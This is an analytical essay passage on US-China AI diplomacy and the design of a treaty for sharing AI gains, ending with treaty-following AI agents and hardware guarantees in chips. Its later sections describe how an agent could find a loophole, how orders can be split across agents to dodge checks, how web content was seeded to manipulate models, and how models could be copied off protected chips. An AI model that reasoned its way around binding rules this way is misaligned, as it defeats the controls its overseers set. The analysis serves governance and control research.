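Talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus, so one government can delay them. Parties to the UN convention on inhumane weapons have discussed these systems for more than a decade. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 had to decide what to do next. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) describes Russia as the main obstacle. The meeting ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

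In the General Assembly, by contrast, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports wide support for a resolution on the same subject that autumn. The United States had voted for earlier versions in 2023 and 2024 but against one in 2025. The resolutions differed somewhat from year to year, but the change of administration more likely explains the switch.

### What China has proposed

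China has presented itself as the defender of UN rules on AI. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes an October 2026 document, the "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

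These proposals appeal to a real grievance. Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly poorer countries, took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. China offers those countries a role in AI governance and some technology.

But the proposals have so far required China to give up almost nothing. It has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories or to accept a limit on its own systems. It supports rules for civilian AI in a forum where many states support it, and it has declined the more detailed texts on military AI. A country that is somewhat behind would want international rules if they slowed the leader, whatever it thought of the rules. China's conduct would be better evidence of general respect for AI commitments if it had accepted one that went against its interests.

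### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI became a main subject at the September meeting. Before it, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote, meaning the US Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Xi seemed to disagree. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

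The September summit produced two steps on AI, and each government published its own account of them. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two side by side:

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

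Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, he and Xi had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) kept the ordinary one. The difference could matter in a dispute, because a later government could argue that "super intelligence" covers only systems far beyond today's.

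The channel is meant to let either side warn the other quickly when something goes wrong with an AI model. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders reached no formal AI agreement in Washington. Still, the channel was more than the Biden administration had managed. Biden's officials held only one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

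After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the rule in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that picked its own targets in a small raid would break the first version of the rule but might comply with the second.

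The Chinese account mentions neither. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military use. Trump told NBC that the two sides wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

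This commitment was weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments reported in matching words. If the United States let AI systems start an attack, China could not point to any text that the United States had broken. The two governments may have agreed to more in private, as Roosevelt and Churchill did at Quebec in 1943, when they secretly agreed to share atomic research. But the United States stopped sharing that research with Britain in 1946, after Roosevelt had died and Churchill had left office.

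### The agreement on supply chains

The American government has put more effort into a different kind of agreement, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. Its members supply what AI development needs, from minerals to chipmaking machines. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it had 24 countries as well as the EU and Taiwan by mid-2026. In June, 35 economies signed a statement on AI opportunity at its second summit.

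In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that nine governments had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) summarises the report and names the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports ten signatories, so one more government may have signed by the time it was published.

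The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration agreed to identify technology and infrastructure that China might interfere with, share information about weak points in supply, and protect AI technology whose theft could give another state a military advantage. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) explains that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Bean notes the complaint that Pax Silica is non-binding and centred on American interests, but considers it the best forum available.

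The declaration appeared in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and three days before that meeting the United States tightened its limits on the chips China can buy. Washington was courting the countries it depended on while discussing guardrails with China, the rival it was trying to slow.

### Whether the leader avoids obligations more than the follower

A simple count is inconclusive. The United States joined or accepted all eight multilateral texts in the table from 2023 and 2024, and China joined or accepted four. From 2025 on, the United States supported one of four texts and China supported three, excluding the San Francisco Declaration because it is directed at China.

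The leader thus looked more cooperative than the follower for two years and less cooperative for the next two. The United States' lead barely changed during that time, so it can't explain the reversal, but the change of president can. This is an example of the type shift problem. Fifteen months after Bletchley, the signatories were dealing with an American government that no longer believed in the process.

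The new US government also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and in January 2026 it ordered withdrawal from dozens of other international bodies. The United States has no great lead in most of those fields, so it might have refused AI commitments even if China had been ahead in AI.

The commitments in the count are also not equivalent. China's four absences before 2025 include a European convention it had not helped to write and an American declaration on military AI that it had little reason to endorse. The EU, which is well behind both powers, has joined every commitment open to it and passed a binding AI law. That fits the idea that states that are behind favor rules, but the EU regulates most things more heavily than the United States does. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing some of the law's main requirements, partly because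 European companies feared falling further behind.

### How the governments' reasons fit the four views

The pessimistic view predicts that a leader will refuse rules that threaten its lead, and American officials have said roughly this. Vance tied his criticism of regulation to American leadership, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The view also explains why China prefers rules made at the UN, where a majority could restrain the leader, and why neither country joined the statement on military AI at A Coruña. It explains less well why the United States endorsed AI texts in 2023 and 2024, though those texts were quite possibly so weak that a leader had no reason to avoid them.

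Pax Silica supports the pessimistic argument about dependence. The United States has been most active in making agreements about imports it still needs, such as Japanese materials and Dutch machines. The argument implies that American interest in these agreements would fade if AI replaced the imports.

China and the United States both still want willing partners, which fits the legitimacy view. China promises developing countries a voice and technology, and the United States describes Pax Silica as a shared endeavour. But the United States still did not accept the panel after losing the vote 117 to 2, and no ally is known to have withheld anything from it because of that vote. Disapproval alone did the United States little harm, as Brooks and Wohlforth also found after the Iraq war.

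The record gives the least support to the view that domestic institutions will make a state keep its international commitments. Congress had not written the Bletchley promises into a statute and no court could enforce them, so nobody in the American government was in a position to defend them. Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. Trump's remark about the Justice Department suggests that he thinks domestic law is enough, but the department answers to the president, so it is poorly suited to restraining the government's own conduct. Human control of nuclear weapons is the hopeful case, because it was established policy before Lima and Bessent's comments imply that the present administration still accepts something like it.

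No government has needed to find a legal way out of its AI commitments. Summit statements are not legally binding, so a state can abandon one without pleading a fundamental change of circumstances.

### Why the record says little about a decisive lead

Neither the United States nor China has yet had an AI lead large enough that it no longer needed other countries. In November 2026 the United States still bought its best chips from Taiwan, and Trump was asking Xi to buy more American farm products. Their conduct so far is therefore evidence of how states behave with, at most, a modest lead.

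Neither government has faced the temptation at issue. A state gains nothing by breaking a promise to study risks together, so keeping that promise is no evidence of what it would do with 5,000 units at stake. The governments might have been tempted to break their promises on nuclear and military AI, but outsiders cannot check whether they kept them.

Refusing to sign is also weak evidence of whether a state would break its treaties. Suppose an observer thinks a dominant United States is equally likely to keep its treaties or break them, and suppose a government that would break them has a 60 percent chance of refusing a statement like the Paris one, compared with 50 percent for a government that would keep them. The refusal should then raise the observer's estimate of a future breach from 50 percent to about 55 percent (0.6 ÷ 1.1).

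A state's refusal to sign a declaration could raise or lower confidence in the commitments it does make. A government that takes its promises seriously has more reason to be careful about making them than one that plans to ignore them. The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea but follows most of its rules, while China joined and then rejected the ruling against it. If careful governments refuse more often, the United States' refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration should make an observer slightly more confident in whatever it does sign.

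The three years since the Bletchley summit tell us more about whether the United States or China would sign the sharing treaty than about whether either would keep it. The United States has so far refused even a scientific panel that could only write reports. China has called for the benefits of AI to reach every country, but has never said how much of its own benefits it would give up.

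## Treaty terms meant to survive a shift in power

Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest in sharing its future gains from AI. But while each is still unsure of gaining a decisive lead, it would have a strong reason to sign a treaty on sharing them, and negotiators could use that period to include terms that would make a later breach harder.

### Why both sides gain by signing early

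Forethought values each outcome of the AI race by its base-10 logarithm, so the loser's 1 unit has a value of 0 and the winner's 10,000 units have a value of 4. A state with probability p of winning has an expected value of 4p from the race, and should prefer any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p) units to racing. At even odds, the threshold is 100 units.

If each state would settle for 100 units, they have 9,800 left to divide as they like. This surplus shrinks as one of them becomes more likely to win.

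| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Left to divide (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

The United States would accept an equal split until its chance of winning the race reached about 92 percent. But it would probably demand more long before then, because China would soon prefer getting only 3 units to racing.

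Delay therefore tends to shrink the surplus. Suppose the odds are even today, and both governments expect news within a year that will raise one side's chance to 90 percent. Whichever side the news favours, the surplus will fall from 9,800 units to about 6,020. Forethought shows that if neither side can predict which way the odds will move, the expected surplus can only shrink. A state already ahead may want to hold out for better terms, but the other can offer it a larger share to sign now.

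The result depends on both governments being cautious. A government that valued every unit equally would consider the race worth 5,000.5 units, so it would have no reason to accept 5,000. Overconfidence is less of an obstacle. If both states thought they had a 90 percent chance of winning, each would still settle for 3,980 units. But if both put their chances at 95 percent, their demands would add up to 12,620 units, more than the total available.

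The treaty doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth signing, but China would need it to be much more reliable if signing meant slowing its own AI programme. If the treaty had an even chance of holding, and the race went ahead as before whenever it failed, signing would be worth about 700 units to each side. But suppose China trusted the treaty and slowed down, leaving it a 10 percent chance of winning if the treaty failed. Signing would then be worth only about 110 units to China, barely more than racing without a treaty.

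### Growing in step

The two states could avoid a single enormous payment at the end by growing at the same rate. They would check each other's resources at intervals and retaliate against small breaches. Forethought gives three conditions for this to work: each side can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Arms control treaties such as START relied on similar mutual checks.

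Smaller steps reduce the lead a state can gain by cheating, but the states need more of them. To get from 10 units to 5,000, each state has to grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings. A state that secretly took one doubling early would have twice its rival's resources, which might be enough to win. With steps of 10 percent, secretly taking one early would give it a lead of only 10 percent, but the states would need about 65 steps, or slightly more than one a month if the whole process took five years.

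Inspectors would have to keep up with that pace and find what a government was hiding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on chips that could prove how their owners use them, describes how a state could divert some of its chips to a secret data centre and plausibly deny knowing where they were. The report also stresses that verification works only when a threat of punishment backs it up.

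Balanced growth therefore requires both states to stay strong, but its main attraction is that it also helps keep them strong. However, the leading state has to slow down or help its rival catch up, which is a smaller sacrifice when the lead is a few months than when it is several years. The two states would also have to stop any third country from overtaking them while they held each other back.

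### Agreeing in stages

A more modest treaty could cover only the resources the parties expect to use in the next 20 years and commit them to renegotiate before then. This would help governments that do not yet know what they are giving away. Forethought cites as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

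Negotiating a treaty in stages works badly if power shifts between rounds. The stronger state will get better terms in the second round, so the weaker one loses much of the protection it wanted from the first. Both also have a reason to race as the first deal's expiry approaches, because whoever is ahead will have more bargaining power, and that deal may collapse early.

Antarctica was an easier case because no signatory could gain control of the world by getting ahead there. Short stages suit a treaty whose subject the parties don't yet understand, but are much less suitable for the sharing treaty, which is meant to settle each party's share before anyone knows who will be stronger.

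### Leaving assets with someone else

In an escrow, a third party holds property and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place money, other assets or computing capacity in escrow, and forfeit them if it used its AI lead to crush a rival. This would give the United States a material reason to behave well even if it no longer cared about its reputation with other states.

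The first difficulty is when to return the deposit. If the United States got it back on a fixed date, it could wait and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the owner can keep using while it is in escrow. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and run them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. Another option is to return the deposit well after the United States reached an agreed level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

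A large enough deposit is also hard to arrange. The winner of the AI race would gain 5,000 units by defaulting on the sharing treaty, but the United States has only 10 units when it signs. Even if it deposited everything it owned, it would still have an overwhelming reason to default, so the power shift problem remains. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But the threat of losing even the original Declaration of Independence might not persuade an American president to hand over half of the country's wealth.

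A growing deposit is more promising, but it would eventually have to be worth about 5,000 units, the same as the debt. By then, the leader would practically have paid in advance. Chips held abroad would also stop providing leverage over the leader if it put all its new ones at home. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, which suggests that this could happen quickly. The treaty would have to fix the share of chips held abroad rather than the number.

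Finally, a state with a large military advantage might take its property back by force. Patell and Guest note that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both places at once. This makes a breach harder but still possible, and a small host country might hesitate to provoke a superpower on the rival's behalf.

The host and both powers would also have to trust the building and everything in it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared data centre where inspectors could rerun samples of a country's AI work. Any company that supplied the centre's chips might have built a hidden weakness into them, and ruling this out could take years of collaboration. An escrow centre would face the same problem, since such a weakness might let the owner of the models copy them out and disable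 the host's controls before breaking the treaty.

### A shared army or a shared laboratory

The United States and China could also build a force strong enough to enforce the treaty against either of them. Forethought imagines an impartial military run by AI systems that both countries had designed and bound to the treaty's terms. It argues that world police forces have never been feasible because any force strong enough to be credible is also the most valuable one to capture. AI systems might be harder to bribe or take over than generals.

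The UN Charter provided for a much weaker force. Under Article 43, members were to make troops available to the Security Council through special agreements, but no state has concluded one. Governments that would not provide troops to the UN seem unlikely to create an army that could defeat them. The force would also have to grow as fast as the leading state did, and both governments would have to be certain that the force's AI systems would obey only the treaty. Forethought admits that officials may find such arrangements too strange and untested.

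Joint development looks more familiar, since the early members of the European Union gradually merged their trade policy and much of their economic regulation, partly to make war between them harder to imagine. Forethought also cites a 2025 proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for the major powers to develop the most advanced AI together. If neither state had a separate programme, neither could win the race and then break its promise to the other.

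Finke sees two political obstacles to a global AI project. It would need a degree of coordination that may be unprecedented, and if it succeeded, it might become powerful compared with any single member. A country whose participation was essential would also gain a great deal of influence over the others.

Britain contributed scientists and early research to the atomic bomb, but the large plants were in the United States, so the Americans could stop sharing and carry on alone. A joint AI project would protect China better if each country held parts that the other could not quickly replace. Either country could still leave, but it would lose more by doing so. Britain left the European Union in 2020, after almost half a century of integration, knowing that it would lose easy access to its largest market.

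### How easy it should be to leave

Most of these devices would need a treaty with rules for leaving and changing it. The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a draft treaty to stop the race, not to share its proceeds. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and put most AI chips under international monitoring. In a conference version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept that the treaty would end the United States' technological lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

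The MIRI draft would let a state withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, as many arms treaties do, but only with 12 months' notice. During that year the state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, it would still face "Protective Actions", which could include sabotage or military strikes on its data centres.

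The draft's commentary concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suggests tougher options, including placing important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it. To justify the threat of force, the draft relies on a right of pre-emptive self-defence, but states have disputed the scope of that right for decades, and no treaty can override the UN Charter's limits on the use of force.

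Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal from a treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI. The period is meant to let members respond if a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to match them and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest such project to date took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the centre was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements compared by two political scientists.

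Finke's figure would need to change if builders became faster, or if the members could reliably predict or prevent such projects. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The two proposals differ because short notice of withdrawal helps members respond to a threat from outside the treaty, while long notice helps them respond to a member that is leaving. A departing member is the greater danger for a treaty meant to survive a shift in power between its own members. The treaty could compromise by requiring long notice but allowing a faster exit if inspectors confirm that an outsider is approaching the limit.

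| Treaty or proposal | Duration | Notice | Reason required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least about 14 years | 2 years | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, then 5-year extensions | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
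| Finke's proposal | 5 years, plus 2 | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| MIRI's draft | Unlimited | 12 months | Extraordinary events |

Finke's treaty would last five years, giving a new organisation time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing for a sudden expansion. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by having no end date.

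### Changing the rules and settling disputes

A treaty on AI also has to keep up with the technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international security arrangements and found that several had struggled to adapt to developments such as hypersonic weapons and synthetic biology. If the rules are too rigid, a state can get ahead by methods they don't cover. But if they are too easy to change, a state that is already ahead can press the others to weaken them.

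The MIRI draft deals with this by separating technical limits from the main text. Officials could adjust the limits on training and chip clusters quickly, subject to later review, but amendments would need the agreement of every member of an Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect the council to begin with just the United States and China, so the two could rewrite the treaty for everyone if they agreed, and either could block an amendment.

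*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads this power more widely. A third of the parties would have to support considering an amendment, and any single party could defeat it. Both versions provide for a review conference every three years.

Neither version could stop a dominant state from threatening to leave unless the others gave it better terms. Russia got the Black Sea restrictions lifted by renouncing them first, and Britain gave up its veto over American atomic weapons in a lawful negotiation that it needed to succeed. A veto legally protects the weaker party's rights, but the weaker party may still trade those rights for an offer it values more.

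Terms for settling disputes have a similar limit. A commission that needs both sides' consent can clear up misunderstandings but can't restrain a state that no longer wants to cooperate. START and New START each set up a commission of American and Russian officials that decided by consensus. START's commission resolved several disputes, according to Wasil and colleagues. But by January 2023 Russia had not met the United States in New START's commission since October 2021, and the next month Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine.

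The website version of the MIRI draft would work faster. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A council of 15 members could then decide by majority that the state had broken the treaty, order it to give up AI hardware, and call for sanctions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats but no veto. The speed would matter in a contest where a few months might be decisive, since the dispute procedure under the Vienna Convention can take about 31 months and produces only advice.

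### Two treaties that met a change in power

The Washington Naval Treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan came to resent this ratio as its ambitions grew, and it was already cheating before it gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. That notice ended the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936. The exit clause delayed an open break and gave the other navies time to prepare, as its drafters intended, but it could not make the ratio acceptable to a government that now wanted equality.

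The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but it lasted only until the United States no longer valued the bargain. By 2002 Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and the United States was more worried about missiles from smaller states. When the United States left, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect. Russia could still have destroyed American cities, but that threat was useless for keeping the United States in a treaty that limited defences which could not yet stop a Russian attack.

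In both cases the terms affected how the treaty ended more than whether it ended. They still have some value because they give rivals warning. A rival with two years' warning can build ships, and one with a year's warning of an AI breakout might be able to harden its defences or sabotage a data centre. The warning would be of little use if the leader could already win by the time it gave notice.

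### What studies of other treaties found

Individual cases can mislead. In 2022 the legal scholar Steven Hoffman and his colleagues published the largest study of how treaties perform in general. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties, but only 82 reported enough detail for the researchers to combine their results statistically. A co-author told Nautilus that these covered 53 treaties, out of more than 250,000 in existence.

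Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that showed promise outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

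This is discouraging for treaties that rely on reports and review conferences. It is also discouraging, though less obviously, for treaties that rely on enforcement, because sanctions and expulsion hurt only a state that still needs the other members. Trade treaties may work because each member wants access to the others' markets and can lose it.

The findings need some caution because the researchers could analyse only treaties that had already been studied quantitatively, and failing to detect an effect does not prove that there was none. They also left out treaties between two countries, a category that includes most nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow and would include the sharing treaty. Governments may be more willing to accept enforcement when they already intend to comply, as Downs and colleagues' argument about selection suggests, so adding sanctions to a treaty that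 its members disliked might achieve less.

In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports that treaties had their largest measured effects when governments signed them, much smaller effects at ratification, and none when they came into force. Hoffman argues that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments regard as normal, and that this matters more than the later legal process. The pattern could also arise because governments sign when they have already decided to change their policy. Either way, the evidence gives little support to the hope that a sharing treaty's legal force would make it more effective years later, when payment was due.

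### What the weaker side would still need

Balanced growth, joint development and a ban on superintelligence all aim to prevent a decisive lead. If they succeed, no one has to rely on a dominant state to keep its word. They depend on both sides remaining strong enough to punish cheating, but they also help to preserve that strength.

Escrow and a joint enforcer can also be set up before one state takes the lead, but they have to keep working afterwards. The weaker state might have lost its power by then, so the host country or the shared force would need enough power of its own to resist the leader. The host could resist a leader that still feared retaliation, but it is hard to see how any small country could resist a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

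Renegotiation, notice periods, sanctions and dispute councils depend most on the weaker side's remaining power. They give the weaker side a signal or permission to act, which is useful only if it still can. If China had nothing left that the United States wanted or feared, it would gain little from a year's warning or a majority vote in its favour.

The simplest sharing treaty is badly designed because neither state has to share anything until the race is over. A better version would have the two states exchange half of their gains from AI every year from the day they signed, partly in chips and technical knowledge. If the United States then pulled ahead, China would already have received much of its share and might be strong enough to insist on the rest. The United States would have to start sharing while it was still worried about losing. Its current policy instead limits the AI chips that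 China can buy.

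## Commitments built into AI systems and chips

Treaties are hard to enforce against a state that no longer fears retaliation. But a state with a large AI lead would probably rely on AI agents for much of its administration and fighting, and engineers might be able to design those agents to refuse to break a treaty. This safeguard would not need a strong rival to enforce it, but it would have to work in untested situations, and the leading state would have to be unable or unwilling to remove it.

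### How a treaty-following agent would work

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose treaty-following AI to address the risk that obedient AI agents will break treaties more readily than human officials do. A treaty-following agent follows its government's orders unless they would breach a named treaty. It doesn't have to respect the law or fear punishment. The treaty works like a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how an AI system should behave.

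The simplest version uses models that reason in writing before they act. Suppose a treaty between the United States and China says, "A party's AI agents shall not interrupt the other party's civilian electricity supply." An American commander orders an agent to black out a Chinese naval base for six hours, but the base shares a substation with a nearby city.

| Step | What the agent does with the order |
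|---|---|
| Look for treaty problems | It notices that the order involves an attack on a power supply. |
| Find the relevant clause | It finds the ban on interrupting civilian electricity. |
| Consider possible readings | The ban might cover only attacks aimed at civilians, or any attack that cuts off their power. |
| Consult other authorities | It finds a ruling that a shared substation is part of the civilian supply. |
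| Estimate the legal risk | It puts the chance of a breach at 90 percent, and the treaty allows no more than 10 percent. |
| Act or refuse | It refuses, and suggests cutting a line that serves only the base. |

A full legal analysis before each of an AI agent's actions would be slow and expensive, so Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could save it for doubtful cases, reuse earlier analyses or consult a specialised legal agent. Negotiators could also write much longer treaties, with separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables, because agents can search thousands of pages quickly.

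A government could still get around the rule by dividing the work among several agents. One might map the power grid, another write the software and a third choose the time of the attack. Each could conclude that its part was lawful and that another agent was responsible for any breach. So the treaty would need to require a check of the whole plan. It would also have to cover every government department and contractor. Otherwise, a commander could give the order to an agent that didn't have the rule.

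### Who is responsible for the agent

If an agent broke the treaty anyway, its government might deny responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 rules, a state is responsible for its organs and for anyone acting on its instructions or under its control, whether or not it intended the breach. But the Commission's commentary says that an act of a state must involve some human action or omission. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that the people who deploy and instruct an agent could satisfy this condition.

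Maas and Olasunkanmi also worry that a sophisticated agent might find a loophole. It could reason that the treaty binds only states and that, since it is neither a state nor legally part of one, it can follow orders that breach the treaty. Giving agents legal personality under international law would make this problem worse by separating them from the state that made the promise. Maas and Olasunkanmi prefer to treat an agent's conduct as the state's own, and suggest that the treaty should say so. This might do little to help China punish a dominant United States, but it would remove the agent's argument that the treaty doesn't apply to it.

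Agents would also need a way to settle disputes over what a treaty means. By default they could use the Vienna Convention's rules, under which a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. But government lawyers often choose the defensible reading that best suits their client, and a government would probably want its agents to do the same. American and Chinese agents might then follow different readings of the same treaty.

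Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore suggest a special tribunal whose rulings would guide both countries' agents. It could decide hypothetical cases so that the agents had rulings to consult before a crisis. The tribunal would be powerful, and a state that disliked its rulings might leave the treaty. A state could also block the appointment of new judges, as the United States did at the WTO, which would leave the agents with only the old rulings.

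Agents that searched the internet for evidence of how states had applied the treaty could be manipulated. *Treaty-Following AI* cites 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims at least a third of the time. Restricting agents to authenticated records would reduce this danger.

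### AI systems and weapons that refuse to attack

Patell and Guest apply similar ideas to a narrower promise, that the United States would not use an AI lead to threaten another country's survival. One option is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the model specifications of American AI systems. The UN Charter already commits the United States to respect sovereignty. The rule would be a mild signal of restraint even if officials could remove it, and a stronger one if they had to follow a public procedure to change it. It would be much harder to make every American system always obey the rule.

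Weapons might also be built to fire only in defence. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed such "active shields" in 1987. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since otherwise the United States could attack with its other weapons. Rivals would need proof that nobody could remove the restriction. The weapons would have to detect attacks reliably, because an American commander might fake an attack to unlock them, or an enemy might disguise a real one to keep them locked.

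A geographical limit is easier to enforce, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself if it enters an adversary's airspace. But such a missile could not be used to retaliate against that adversary, so the limit would suit interceptors and short-range drones better than nuclear weapons meant for deterrence.

Their third device, automatic degradation, would lock or destroy important American assets if the United States struck first, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. This partly avoids the power shift problem, because losing those data centres would harm the United States more as its lead grew. But the penalty would come too late if the strike had already succeeded. A rival could also fake evidence of an American strike to trigger the penalty, so the United States would want a high standard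 of proof.

Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. A switch inside a data centre would not rely on other governments to enforce it.

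### Guarantees in the chips

Whoever controls an AI system's software can usually change its rules. Hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to make this harder by building checks into the chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe a security processor attached to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it.

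A chip could report how its owner was using it without revealing everything it was working on. A government could stop these reports at any time, much as it could expel inspectors. A stricter design would have the chip block forbidden work. Smuggling the chip to a secret data centre would then achieve little, because the chip would still block that work there. Such chips could also prevent a model's owner from copying the model off them or removing its safeguards.

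Each bloc would fear that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest using two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also build its own protective enclosure, one inside the other, so that neither would have to trust the other's parts.

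Inspectors would still need to test finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000, chosen at random, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a state that slipped in 1,000 compromised chips. The chance would exceed 99 percent with 5,000 compromised chips but would be only about 10 percent with 100. Sampling would work well against a state building a large secret data centre, but badly against one trying to copy a powerful model out of the protected system, because that might take just one compromised device.

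Chips made before the rule took effect would be another gap. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every nine months, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI estimates sales are growing, those chips would provide only about 6 percent of the total after three years, but a state could gain a decisive lead before then.

The technology was still a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025, though some components existed. Companies already used security modules commercially, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan were developing others. In February 2026 Patell and Guest cited an estimate that the full system might take several more years. Using it to restrict drones to defence would take longer, and Aarne and Petrie call that one of the most speculative ideas in their report.

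### Whether a trained rule holds in new situations

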